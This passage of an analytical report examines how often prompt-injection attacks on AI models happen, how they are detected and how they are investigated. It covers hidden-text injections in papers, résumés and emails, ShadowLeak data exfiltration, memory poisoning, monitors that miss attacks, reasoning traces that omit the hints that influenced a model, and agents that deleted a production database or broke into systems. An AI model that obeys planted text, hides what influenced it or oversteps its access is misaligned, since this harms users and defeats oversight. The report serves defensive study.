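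Recognising an injection also doesn't stop a model from following it. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages and separately asked them whether the pages contained an injection. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it correctly flagged that injection in the separate test.

Harmless discussion of security is especially hard for detectors to tell from an attack. Shire and Kim's strongest detector flagged 31% of 872 harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. They chose difficult prompts, so the figure does not predict the false-alarm rate in normal use, but it suggests that a company's own security staff could set off many of the alarms. When a user asked why it would be risky to tell a legal research tool to disregard its system prompt, one of Shire and Kim's simpler detectors put the chance of an injection at 72%.

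Combining several detectors does not necessarily help. In *WAInjectBench* (2025), the combined false-alarm rate was nearly the sum of the individual rates, because each detector tended to flag different harmless text.

Monitoring an agent's actions may work better than monitoring the content of its conversations. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared the two approaches. Each monitor's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen harmful run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On injections, the content monitors scored 0.52 and the action monitors up to 0.99.

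Part of this gap comes from the test's design. The harmless runs contained planted instructions too, but the agent refused to follow them, so the planted text could reveal an attempt but not whether it had worked. The runs were also simulated. Monitoring an agent's actions would help less with the fictional accounts-payable assistant, which only wrote a misleading summary.

All these detection rates come from fixed attacks, and attackers who can revise their text after each failure succeed far more often.

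### Crude injections and the sample they leave

Some injections are easy to spot, most clearly blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions. When Chen and colleagues converted their pages from HTML to Markdown, a simpler text format, the models' detection of such orders fell by only about 4 percentage points. It fell by 14 to 16 points for attacks that tried to change the agent's preferences or role, or that lured it with claims about available tools. A language mismatch can also be a clue. In 24% of their pairs, the injection shared no language with the page around it, most often because English text was placed on a page in another language.

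Simple filters miss most attacks. Shire and Kim tested a detector that only matched keywords and similar patterns. It raised no false alarms on their standard test but caught just 3.5% of the injections. It also flagged 23% of a set of harmless prompts that resembled attacks.

The bigger problem for counting attacks is that crude ones are more likely to be collected. In an invented example, half of all injections are crude and half are subtle, and a detector catches 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the subtle ones, so its true sensitivity is 50%. If researchers build a collection of attacks from its alarms, 90% of the attacks in it will be crude. If they then test the same detector on new attacks in those proportions, it will catch 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of them. The researchers would overestimate both the share of attacks that are crude and the detector's sensitivity. They would also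 overestimate the sensitivity of a different detector with similar blind spots, though probably by less. Estimating prevalence from a detector's alarms requires correcting for its errors first.

Chen and colleagues collected pages from real traffic only if a classifier flagged them or they matched a text pattern, so their collection could have missed less obvious injections. When they tested the injections unmodified against seven models, the attacks succeeded on only 0.5% to 4% of tasks. Most injections on real websites may be this weak, but the result would be the same if more effective ones had gone undetected.

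The attacks that detectors miss can succeed about as often as the ones they catch. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested two detectors in production use. In its set of attacks, those the detectors missed succeeded between 39% and 44% of the time, compared with 37% to 46% for those they caught.

### Copying a model through ordinary questions

Attacks that look harmless one at a time can still form a pattern. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic alleges that the three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. It attributes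 over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which need not look unusual for a business customer. One typical prompt, which many honest customers could have written, told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights backed by complete reasoning. According to Anthropic, the prompt stood out because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. In DeepSeek's case, accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic used internet addresses and other data attached to the requests to attribute the campaigns to particular companies. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms and corroborated some of the findings.

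Many weak clues can outweigh a low base rate because their effects multiply. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to a copier, and a certain kind of prompt is twice as likely to come from a copier as from anyone else. Each such prompt doubles the odds that the account is copying. After 17 of them, the odds are 131,072 times as high, and copying is slightly more likely than not. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats each prompt as independent, and an honest company that runs the same template all day also sends thousands of similar prompts. Clues of a different kind, such as shared payment details, are therefore especially valuable.

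Anthropic says the copiers tried to break up the pattern by buying access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

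These are one company's claims about its competitors. Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations and raised the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic found campaigns that were large and repetitive enough to detect, and a slower copier with better-separated accounts might still be unnoticed. Even for the known cases, a statistician would have to decide whether to count three campaigns, 24,000 accounts or 16 million exchanges.

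Only the provider could have seen this pattern, because no customer had access to the other accounts. A thief who sends one manipulated invoice to one manufacturer creates no such pattern. If the same hidden text reached hundreds of companies that used the same assistant, the provider might be able to connect the cases, but only if it had kept the text and was allowed to compare data across customers.

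## What records does an attack on a model leave?

After the fictional manufacturer sends $40,000 to a thief, someone there may wonder whether the AI assistant played a part. Whether anyone can find out depends on what records the companies involved stored that day and how long they kept them.

An investigator would most want the complete text that the model received, because it contained the hidden instruction. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists complete model inputs among the records needed to reconstruct an incident. Here they would include the system prompt, the email as the software passed it to the model, and any other documents the application retrieved. A screenshot from the employee would not show the instruction, because the text was invisible on screen.

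The investigator would also want the assistant's output, to confirm that it called the new bank details verified. Its tool calls and their results would show whether it had looked anything up first. The model's version and settings matter because the same text might have no effect on another version. A reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model produces before its answer, might explain the mistake. The user's identity would show whose session it was.

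Some assistants keep notes between conversations, so an investigator would also need a history of changes to those notes. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes attacks in which malicious text enters an agent's memory or document store in one session and causes harm in another. The transcript of the harmful session might then show where the agent fetched the text from, but not how it got there.

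### What ordinary products keep

Many applications record their own activity in formats published by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to AI models. Software that follows it should not record instructions, inputs or outputs unless a developer turns this on, because this content is sensitive and often large. Recording retrieved documents and the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional. For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls. The conventions are still in development, so the defaults could change.

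A default record of the accounts-payable case might show that the application sent a chat request to a named model at 10:14, that the input was 2,400 tokens long and the output 130, and that the model stopped normally. The hidden instruction would have made the input slightly longer, but emails vary in length.

The table compares these defaults with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on its user's machine. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined what OpenClaw leaves on disk by comparing copies of the disk taken before and after each action (*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*). The operator in the last column is whoever runs the application, which for OpenClaw is usually the user.

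| Evidence | Recorded under OpenTelemetry's defaults? | On disk after an OpenClaw session? | Who is likeliest to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input, with retrieved documents | No | Messages and tool results, but not the input as assembled for the model | Operator |
| System instructions | No | The files that OpenClaw builds them from | Operator |
| Model version and settings | Yes, where available | Model name and reasoning level | Operator, though only the provider knows of unannounced changes |
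| Reasoning trace | No | Whatever the provider sent, often a summary | Provider |
| Tool calls with results | The tool's name, but not what went in or came out | Yes | Operator |
| Output | Only its length | Yes | Operator |
| Memory changes | At most, that a tool ran | Current memory files, and edits the agent made with its file tools | Operator |
| User identity | A conversation identifier, if available | The sender's name and account, on some channels | Operator |

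OpenClaw's transcripts provide a lot of evidence, and an investigator can still read them after a user deletes a session, because the program only renames the transcript and removes it from an index. A tool call that appears in the runtime logs but not in the transcript suggests that somebody altered the transcript. An investigator may be unable to check for this after a day or so, because OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours when its logging starts up.

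Other products leave fewer records. Gruber and Hilgert cite an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of agents, in which investigators recovered no structured records of tool calls. Some developer tools record more than OpenTelemetry advises. AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, records inputs and outputs by default once a developer sets up its telemetry.

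Microsoft's Copilot is closer to what an ordinary office would use. Microsoft logs Copilot activity automatically for organisations that have auditing enabled, and keeps the logs for 180 days by default. According to CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), a practical guide for administrators, an entry shows that a conversation took place and which files Copilot accessed, but not the wording. Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses* says that Copilot Chat stores the prompts and responses themselves in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, for a period set by the organisation's own policies.

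If the manufacturer had used Copilot, an investigator would therefore have had a fair chance of tracing the attack. The audit entry could have led to the conversation, the hidden folder could have led to the summary, and the email might still have been in the inbox with its invisible text. But the investigator would first have needed a reason to suspect the assistant, and would then have had to check all three places.

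Audit coverage also depends on the product and its settings. According to an undated Microsoft guide, Copilot's audit logs leave out some information, including the identity of the device and any use of Copilot in Teams meetings with transcripts turned off. Microsoft may have closed these gaps since. For AI applications from other companies, Microsoft provides audit logs only if the customer turns on pay-as-you-go billing, and retention policies cover the text itself only if the customer has also chosen to capture content.

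### How long a record has to last

A record helps only if it still exists when somebody asks for it. Suppose that victims discover attacks after an average delay of D days, and that an attack still undiscovered is equally likely to come to light on any given day. If the operator keeps records for R days, then:

share of discovered attacks whose records survive = 1 − e^(−R/D)

If attacks took an average of 60 days to discover (an invented figure), 24-hour logs would still exist for under 2% of discovered attacks, 30-day logs for 39%, and 180-day logs for 95%. If the average were 200 days, 180-day logs would still exist for only 59%. Keeping logs for six months would be plenty for the $40,000 payment, but perhaps not for an assistant that slightly favours one supplier's offers.

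Retention also matters for a memory attack, because the company may delete its logs of the attacker planting the text before the harm occurs. If the attacker planted the text in January and the harm followed in August, a company that keeps logs for 180 days would have a record of the harmful session but not of the session in which the text was planted.

### Records on somebody else's servers

A company can only keep records of what passes through its own systems. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes the security company's demonstration of an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers sources and writes reports. If a user had connected the agent to Gmail and let it browse the web, a single email with hidden instructions could make it send private information from the inbox to an attacker. The user did not have to click anything and saw no sign of the attack.

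In earlier demonstrations, the data left when the user's device loaded an image, and a company's network logs could in principle record that request. In ShadowLeak, the agent sent the data directly from OpenAI's servers, so the request never crossed the company's network. The company might still have had the email, but only OpenAI could have recorded the data leaving.

Radware published its findings on September 18, 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. OpenAI had already fixed the flaw by then. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) says Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on June 18 and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The researchers' demonstration does not show whether criminals had used the same method. If they had, a victim would have found no trace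 of it in its own network logs.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, describe a mismatch between who needs evidence and who has it. They rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears. The memory of the processors running the model goes first, because later requests overwrite it. The assembled input goes next, and is usually lost when the request ends unless someone has logged it. Training data and model weights last longest, but they usually stay with the developer. The company that suffers the loss therefore has to arrange in advance to capture the short-lived evidence and ask the developer for the rest, although no standard procedure exists for asking.

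The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model before anyone investigates. Forensic examiners can usually return to a preserved copy of a disk, but a customer has no copy of a hosted model. A model's name in a log does not prove that the provider left the model unchanged. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose that providers issue a verifiable, timestamped record tying each observed behaviour to an exact model version, configuration and set of retrieved data. They acknowledge that nobody has tested their workflow across a body of real investigations.

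### Reasoning that is missing or misleading

A reasoning trace could be the best evidence of an attack, because it could show that the model acted on the planted text, but the customer often doesn't have the full trace. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw stores whatever reasoning the provider sends, and that the providers of current leading models such as Claude and Gemini send only a summary, sometimes with an encrypted version that the customer can't read. Providers probably do this partly to make copying harder, since competitors could use the full reasoning to train their own models. A customer such as a law firm or hospital may also ask its provider to store nothing, for privacy, which leaves neither of them with records to consult later.

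The summaries can still be useful, and Gruber and Hilgert found those from Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful. However, even a complete trace may leave out what influenced the model. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

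*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a similar test on twelve models with publicly available weights. It used 498 questions and six types of hint, and the hint changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. The share of those cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The acknowledgement rate also varied by type of hint, with a low of 35.5%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a customer who receives only the answer loses much of the evidence.

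These percentages depend partly on the classification method. When Young previously classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The percentages also come from tests with quiz hints rather than attacks. In another experiment that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The planted note in the accounts-payable case, with its claim that someone has checked the bank details, looks more like a helpful hint than a harmful one, so a model might well use it without comment.

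The effect on an investigation is easy to calculate. Let p be the investigator's initial estimate of the probability that the planted text influenced the model, and let a be the share of influenced traces that acknowledge it. If a model that was not influenced never claims to have been, then a trace that doesn't mention the text leaves this probability:

P(influenced | no mention) = p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + 1 − p)

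Suppose an investigator starts from an even chance that an attack occurred. If models acknowledge such text 25% of the time, a trace that doesn't mention it lowers the probability of an attack only to 43%. If they acknowledge it 90% of the time, the probability falls to 9%. A trace with no mention could therefore be nearly worthless or quite good evidence, depending on the model, and an investigator would rarely know the rate for the model and attack in question.

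### Reconstructing an incident from logs

Ordinary software records tool calls, so the records don't depend on the model's own account, but they don't always show where a harmful action came from. Cai and colleagues describe a case in which a user of GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that writes research reports, complained that a report contained incorrect information. An analyst considered three possible causes: an error by the model, manipulated web pages, or a poisoned document in the user's knowledge base. The agent's log was enough to rule out the first two.

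But the log listed the agent's steps, such as planning and searching, without the underlying function calls, so the analyst couldn't tell from it where the bad text had entered. The analyst then searched the program's source code and found 1,895 calls that might have let in outside content. Using the log, the analyst could exclude only 377. Checking the other 1,518 by hand would have taken hours.

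Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that groups these calls by the kind of source they read from, so an analyst can limit a query to one source, such as the knowledge base. In eight attack incidents across five applications, an analyst using Origin found the correct entry point every time. The tool works on applications whose developers fixed the sequence of steps in advance. It does not cover agents that choose their own next step, which Cai and colleagues left for future work.

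Origin also can't recover information that nobody stored. If the application logged the arguments of the function call, the analyst can identify the poisoned file and somebody can remove it. Otherwise, the analyst learns only which line of code read the file, and can advise the developers to add logging there.

A small omission from a log can matter as much as a large one. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used saved runs of an agent in a simulated bank. Before each action, the agent had to cite the inputs it relied on, using labels such as "in-3". In one case, the log showed the agent reading a bill and then paying the account listed on it, citing in-3. That label presumably referred to the bill, but without a table linking labels to records, an investigator can't confirm this.

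Yun and colleagues gave such logs to two AI models acting as investigators. In 28 of the 64 cases, the correct answer without the table was that the evidence was insufficient, yet Claude Sonnet named a source in 26 of them. Twenty-two of those guesses were right, but they would not be suitable as evidence in court. Both models gave better-supported answers once they had the table, which would cost almost nothing to store.

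Even with complete records, the runs were often hard to classify. The researchers' fixed rules for what the user had authorised labelled 23 of 694 completed runs as incidents and 394 as harmless, and left 277, or 40%, unresolved. The rules also left 21 of the 48 runs without any attack unresolved, so the attacks were not the main cause. Only three of the 23 incidents had a recorded link from the harmful action back to a relevant earlier input. A separate batch of 54 attacked runs produced four incidents, and in each one the agent omitted the poisoned document from the sources it cited for the harmful action. All four came from one model doing one task, so they do not show how common such omissions are.

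Asking another model to find the cause in the log doesn't work reliably yet. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a customer's message that contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and sends a confirmation. The refund call stands out most, but the mistake was the agent's earlier decision to obey the message. On Who&When, a benchmark for finding the step that caused an agent's failure, the best accuracy the paper cites is about 14%, though newer models may well do better.

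### Why one rerun proves little

An investigator who tests a suspicion by giving the assistant the same email again may not see the same mistake, because models choose their words partly at random, the assembled input changes as documents and memory change, and outside services return different results. Gruber and Hilgert could not make OpenClaw behave identically across runs even after fixing every condition they controlled. When they asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of recurring tasks, so it left traces in different places.

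*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reported harm recurs. The researchers collected 253 public reports of incidents involving agents and built 108 offline replications, covering 96 of the incidents. Each replication had a matched control that lacked only the suspected cause. One replication was based on a 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database. The software's tests used the live database in the replication and a temporary one in the control.

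The reported harm occurred at least once in 89% of the replications, but in individual runs, agents built on five current models repeated the mistake only 18% to 33% of the time, compared with at most 1% in the controls. If those rates applied to a particular incident, a single rerun would fail to reproduce it 67% to 82% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing the harm, an investigator would need 8 runs at the higher rate and 16 at the lower. The rate varies widely between incidents. In a replication of an agent's unauthorised entry into a government health portal, the harm occurred in 14 of 15 runs.

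Repeated runs with a control can provide real evidence. Wang and colleagues define the effect of a suspected cause as a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(harm with the suspected cause present) − P(harm with it removed)

Suppose the manufacturer runs its assistant 15 times on the original email and 15 times on a copy without the hidden text. If the assistant calls the bank details verified five times with the hidden text and never without it, the text raises the error rate by an estimated 33 percentage points. If the text had no effect, all five errors would fall in the hidden-text runs only about 2% of the time. This would show that the text can cause the error but wouldn't prove that it did so on the day, particularly if the provider has changed the model since. The test also requires the original content, so if the thief had put the text on a web page and later removed it,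 the manufacturer might have nothing to test.

An investigator also has to consider that nobody attacked the agent. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues studied, 62 had no attacker, and the agent had missed an ordinary hazard. That proportion probably overstates how rare attacks are, because people notice a deleted database but may not notice a successful injection. Even so, a harmful tool call by itself is weak evidence of an attack.

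### Would better logging help?

In SnailSploit's *AI Breach Detection Gap*, the researcher Kai Aizen argues that better logging wouldn't close the detection gap. After a successful prompt injection, he writes, the log shows only that a user sent a message, the model responded and the session closed normally. He adds that the model can't explain afterwards what happened.

His description fits logs that leave out the content, such as OpenTelemetry's defaults, but not an agent whose operator keeps full transcripts. An agent acts by calling tools, opening files and contacting other computers, and ordinary software can record each of these. Gruber and Hilgert could recover OpenClaw's tool calls with their arguments, results and times, and stored transcripts made it possible to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

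Aizen's claim is more convincing for systems that only give advice. The accounts-payable assistant may leave only an email, a summary, and perhaps a prompt. Those would be enough in this case, because the email contains an instruction to call the bank details verified and the assistant does so in its summary. But if hidden praise in a supplier's brochure made the assistant rank that supplier's offer first, complete records could show that the praise was there without settling whether it changed the ranking, which might be defensible anyway. The company would need to run the assistant repeatedly with and without the praise, and even then it might find only a small effect.

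Logs also help with some steps towards counting an attack more than with others. In the invented example earlier, 2% of attacks on models were counted, and victims traced only half of the attacks they noticed. If perfect records let them trace all of these, the rate would still only rise to 4%. Raising it further would require searching the records for attacks that no victim had noticed. Only an operator that has kept the text can do this, for instance by running a newer detector over last year's conversations.

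Companies have good reasons not to keep every record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that activity logs can contain personal and other sensitive information, and a store of every employee's conversations would itself be a target for an ordinary hack. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) sets the forensic value of extensive logs against storage and processing costs and the legal principle of data minimisation, under which organisations should hold no more personal data than they need. It says these trade-offs have not yet been studied in depth. A company could reduce the privacy risk and the costs by keeping full text only briefly, and only for agents that can move money or read private data, but it would then lose evidence of slower attacks.

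### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

European law will require some of these records. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to identify risks and reconstruct how the system functioned. Providers must keep these logs for at least six months under Article 19, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths*. If discovery takes 60 days on average, as in the example above, about 95% of discovered attacks would be found within six months, while the logs still existed.

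These duties do not apply yet. The EU had set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems but postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system.

It is uncertain how much the Act's record-keeping duties will help. Companies may disagree about whether reconstructing how a system functioned requires the full text of every input, and a log of events without that text would omit most of what an investigator needs to study a prompt injection. The Act also doesn't define a way to prove which version of a model produced a given answer. The duties cover only high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring. An assistant that summarises suppliers' emails probably wouldn't qualify, so these articles wouldn't require the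 manufacturer to keep the one summary that could explain its loss.

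## What harm results when no system is broken into?

The fictional manufacturer lost $40,000 because an employee trusted a false sentence in an AI summary. Many other decisions now depend partly on a model's assessment of a document, such as whether a conference accepts a paper, a recruiter interviews an applicant, a platform approves an advert or a buyer chooses a product. Anyone who can manipulate the assessment may get the decision they want without taking any data. None of these manipulations would be a breach under Verizon's definition, however large the loss.

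Most known cases are attempts to change a model's answers with planted text, which are fairly easy to document because the text is there to read. Showing that the text changed an answer takes an experiment, and showing that the answer then changed somebody's decision is harder still.

### Hidden instructions in academic papers

Conferences and journals ask other researchers to review a paper before accepting it, and some reviewers hand part of the work to an AI model, often against the rules. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before formal review) contained instructions, hidden in white text or tiny type, telling AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. A co-author at KAIST in South Korea called the instruction inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from a conference,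 but one at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI.

Later counts were almost identical. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) found 18 such preprints. According to Smithsonian magazine, the journal *Nature* also found 18, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a review of the field from September 2026, still cites the 2025 figure of 18.

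The counts agree, but the true number may not be close to 18. They cover public preprints, and a search for known phrases misses anything worded differently. Authors can also add an instruction to the copy they submit for review, which only the conference or journal holds, and remove it before publication. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, urged two of the largest machine-learning conferences to search their submissions.

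The hidden instructions that people found may not have worked. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) put five of them into two rejected papers and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for reviews, repeating each of four differently worded requests ten times. The scores showed no measurable change (p = 0.83). They had little room to rise, because GPT-4o had given both papers an average of at least 8 out of 10 in a preliminary test without any hidden text. Stronger instructions written by the researchers did raise the scores.

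Other experiments found large effects. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) hid a sentence recommending acceptance in several versions of one urology paper. With the sentence added, three small, older models went from never recommending acceptance to doing so nearly every time. Some versions contained deliberate scientific flaws, and the share of reviews that identified every flaw fell from 18.9% to 8.5% when the hidden sentence was present.

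Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, asked four models whether to accept or reject each of 180 medical manuscripts, then hid an instruction to recommend the opposite. The recommendation changed in 608 of 720 tests (84%). But the models had initially accepted most of the manuscripts, so in 643 tests the hidden instruction was to reject, which is the opposite of what a dishonest author wants. In the 77 tests where the instruction was to accept, the recommendation changed in 58 (75%).

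As a defence, they told the models to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript. The overall rate fell only to 77%, and they concluded that a warning does little. But the rate for rejections turned into acceptances fell to 31 of 77, or 40%. They ran each condition only once per manuscript and model, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the changes.

None of these experiments included a human reviewer, who might have ignored the model or disagreed with it. The best evidence that hidden text affects real reviews comes from conference organisers who planted it themselves. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the machine-learning conference ICML hid an instruction in every submitted paper. It told any AI model to include two phrases in the review, which the organisers had drawn at random from a list of 170,000. They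 found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI models. The conference then rejected 497 papers connected with these reviewers.

The chance of drawing any given pair of phrases was below one in ten billion, so a match was very strong evidence. The 1% is probably a minimum, because the method mainly catches reviewers who paste a model's output unchanged. An author's instruction to be generous could reach a review in the same way, but it would leave no telltale phrases, and plenty of honest reviews are generous. The ICML result therefore doesn't show whether any author has gained an acceptance through such an instruction.

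Planted text also doesn't show who planted it. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that another large conference, NeurIPS, used the same technique in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who was reviewing for the conference, initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had inserted the text. He changed his mind after finding hidden instructions in a second paper. A researcher who scanned those review copies for attacks could count many honest papers as attacks.

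### Invisible text in résumés

Job applicants use the same trick, but estimates of how often vary widely. The staffing company ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, according to Entrepreneur. Its head of AI solutions told The Independent that the share of all résumés was probably in single digits. Greenhouse, a hiring platform that reviews 300 million résumés a year, found hidden messages in 1% of those it processed over six months. Yet 41% of US job seekers in a Greenhouse survey admitted to using such text, Fortune (2025) reported. Because the 1% is a share of résumés rather than people, both figures could be right if most of these job seekers used hidden text in only a few applications. The scans may also miss a lot of hidden text.

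*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. About 1% contained hidden prompt injections by the paper's definition, but more than 90% of these held only concealed content, such as a list of skills, with no instruction to the model. That leaves at most about 200 résumés with a hidden instruction, or one in a thousand. A statistician who defines prompt injection as text that a model mistakes for an instruction would therefore report less than a tenth as many cases from the same résumés.

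Hidden text can move an applicant up a ranking, at least in a test. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job, all with five years of experience, in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. Adding one sentence that called an applicant exceptionally well qualified raised that applicant by an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 0.6 with GPT-4o-mini. An explicit instruction to rank the applicant above everyone else raised them by 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini.

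The more applicants added the text, the less each gained. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the benefit had almost disappeared once about eight of the ten applicants added it. In a mixed group, where half the applicants had ten years of experience, an instruction could still occasionally move a less experienced applicant above a more experienced one. The experiment only ranked applicants, so it does not show who would have got an interview.

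Evidence from real hiring is anecdotal. HRreview describes a graduate who got no response to 60 job applications, then received several interviews after adding hidden praise to her CV. A London consultant who hid a similar line got five interview invitations before one employer rejected him. Both may be right that the text helped, but they may also have applied for more suitable jobs the second time. To find out, someone would have to send matched applications with and without the text.

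### Companies that plant recommendations

Some businesses put a "Summarize with AI" button on their web pages. Clicking it opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests also include instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant saves these instructions to its memory, they may affect its answers to unrelated questions weeks later.

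Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free online tools for adding such buttons are marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

These figures measure how many companies tried it. Microsoft doesn't say how many links it reviewed or how many people clicked, so a single prompt might have reached one person or a million. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. In its most alarming example, which is hypothetical, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider on a manipulated assistant's advice.

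A victim would have trouble establishing what happened. The planted request arrives through the user's own click, so it may appear in a transcript as the user's own request. The eventual purchase may also be reasonable, because a company that manipulates assistants can still sell a good product.

### How ordinary errors hide an attack

Models make mistakes without any help from attackers, so a wrong decision is weak evidence of manipulation. An organisation might instead look for a rise in its error rate. Suppose that a screening model errs in 5% of cases and that attacks raise this to 5.5%. The number of decisions needed in each of two comparison groups, one with attacks and one without, is approximately:

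n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0520) / 0.000025, which gives about 31,200 decisions in each group.

A very effective attack can raise the overall error rate by only half a percentage point if it affects few cases. If attackers manipulate 1% of cases, and the error rate in those cases jumps from 5% to 55%, the overall rate rises from 5% to 5.5%. The table keeps these error rates fixed and changes only the share of cases manipulated.

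| Share of cases attacked | Overall error rate | Decisions needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | about 430 |
| 1% | 5.5% | about 31,000 |
| 0.5% | 5.25% | about 122,000 |
| 0.1% | 5.05% | about 3 million |

Halving the share of attacked cases roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed, and few organisations make that many. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, decided whether to accept or reject 13,763 papers in 2026, less than half the number one group would need at an attack rate of 1%.

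The formula also works only if somebody knows which decisions were wrong. At ten minutes per decision, checking both groups of 31,200 would take one person about five years of full-time work, and for papers or job applicants the checkers would often disagree. Even a clear rise in the error rate might have another cause, since a new version of the model or a different mix of applicants could easily change it by half a point.

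Looking for the planted text first is far more efficient. An organisation that could sort its cases by whether they contain hidden text would be comparing error rates of 55% and 5%, and the formula then gives about ten cases per group, though it is only a rough guide for groups this small. This works for white text on a white page, but not for manipulation that looks like ordinary writing. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points.

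Statistics can't find a targeted attack on a single decision at all, because one decision has no error rate to compare with another. Knowing that the decision was wrong helps surprisingly little. Suppose that attackers manipulate one decision in 1,000 and always succeed, while the model gets 5% of the others wrong by itself. The probability that a given wrong decision resulted from an attack is then:

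0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%

An investigator would need evidence such as the planted text, or repeated runs of the model with and without that text. If the attacker had chosen a borderline case, such as a paper that honest reviewers might have accepted anyway, nobody would have a wrong decision to investigate.

### Should a bad decision count as a security incident?

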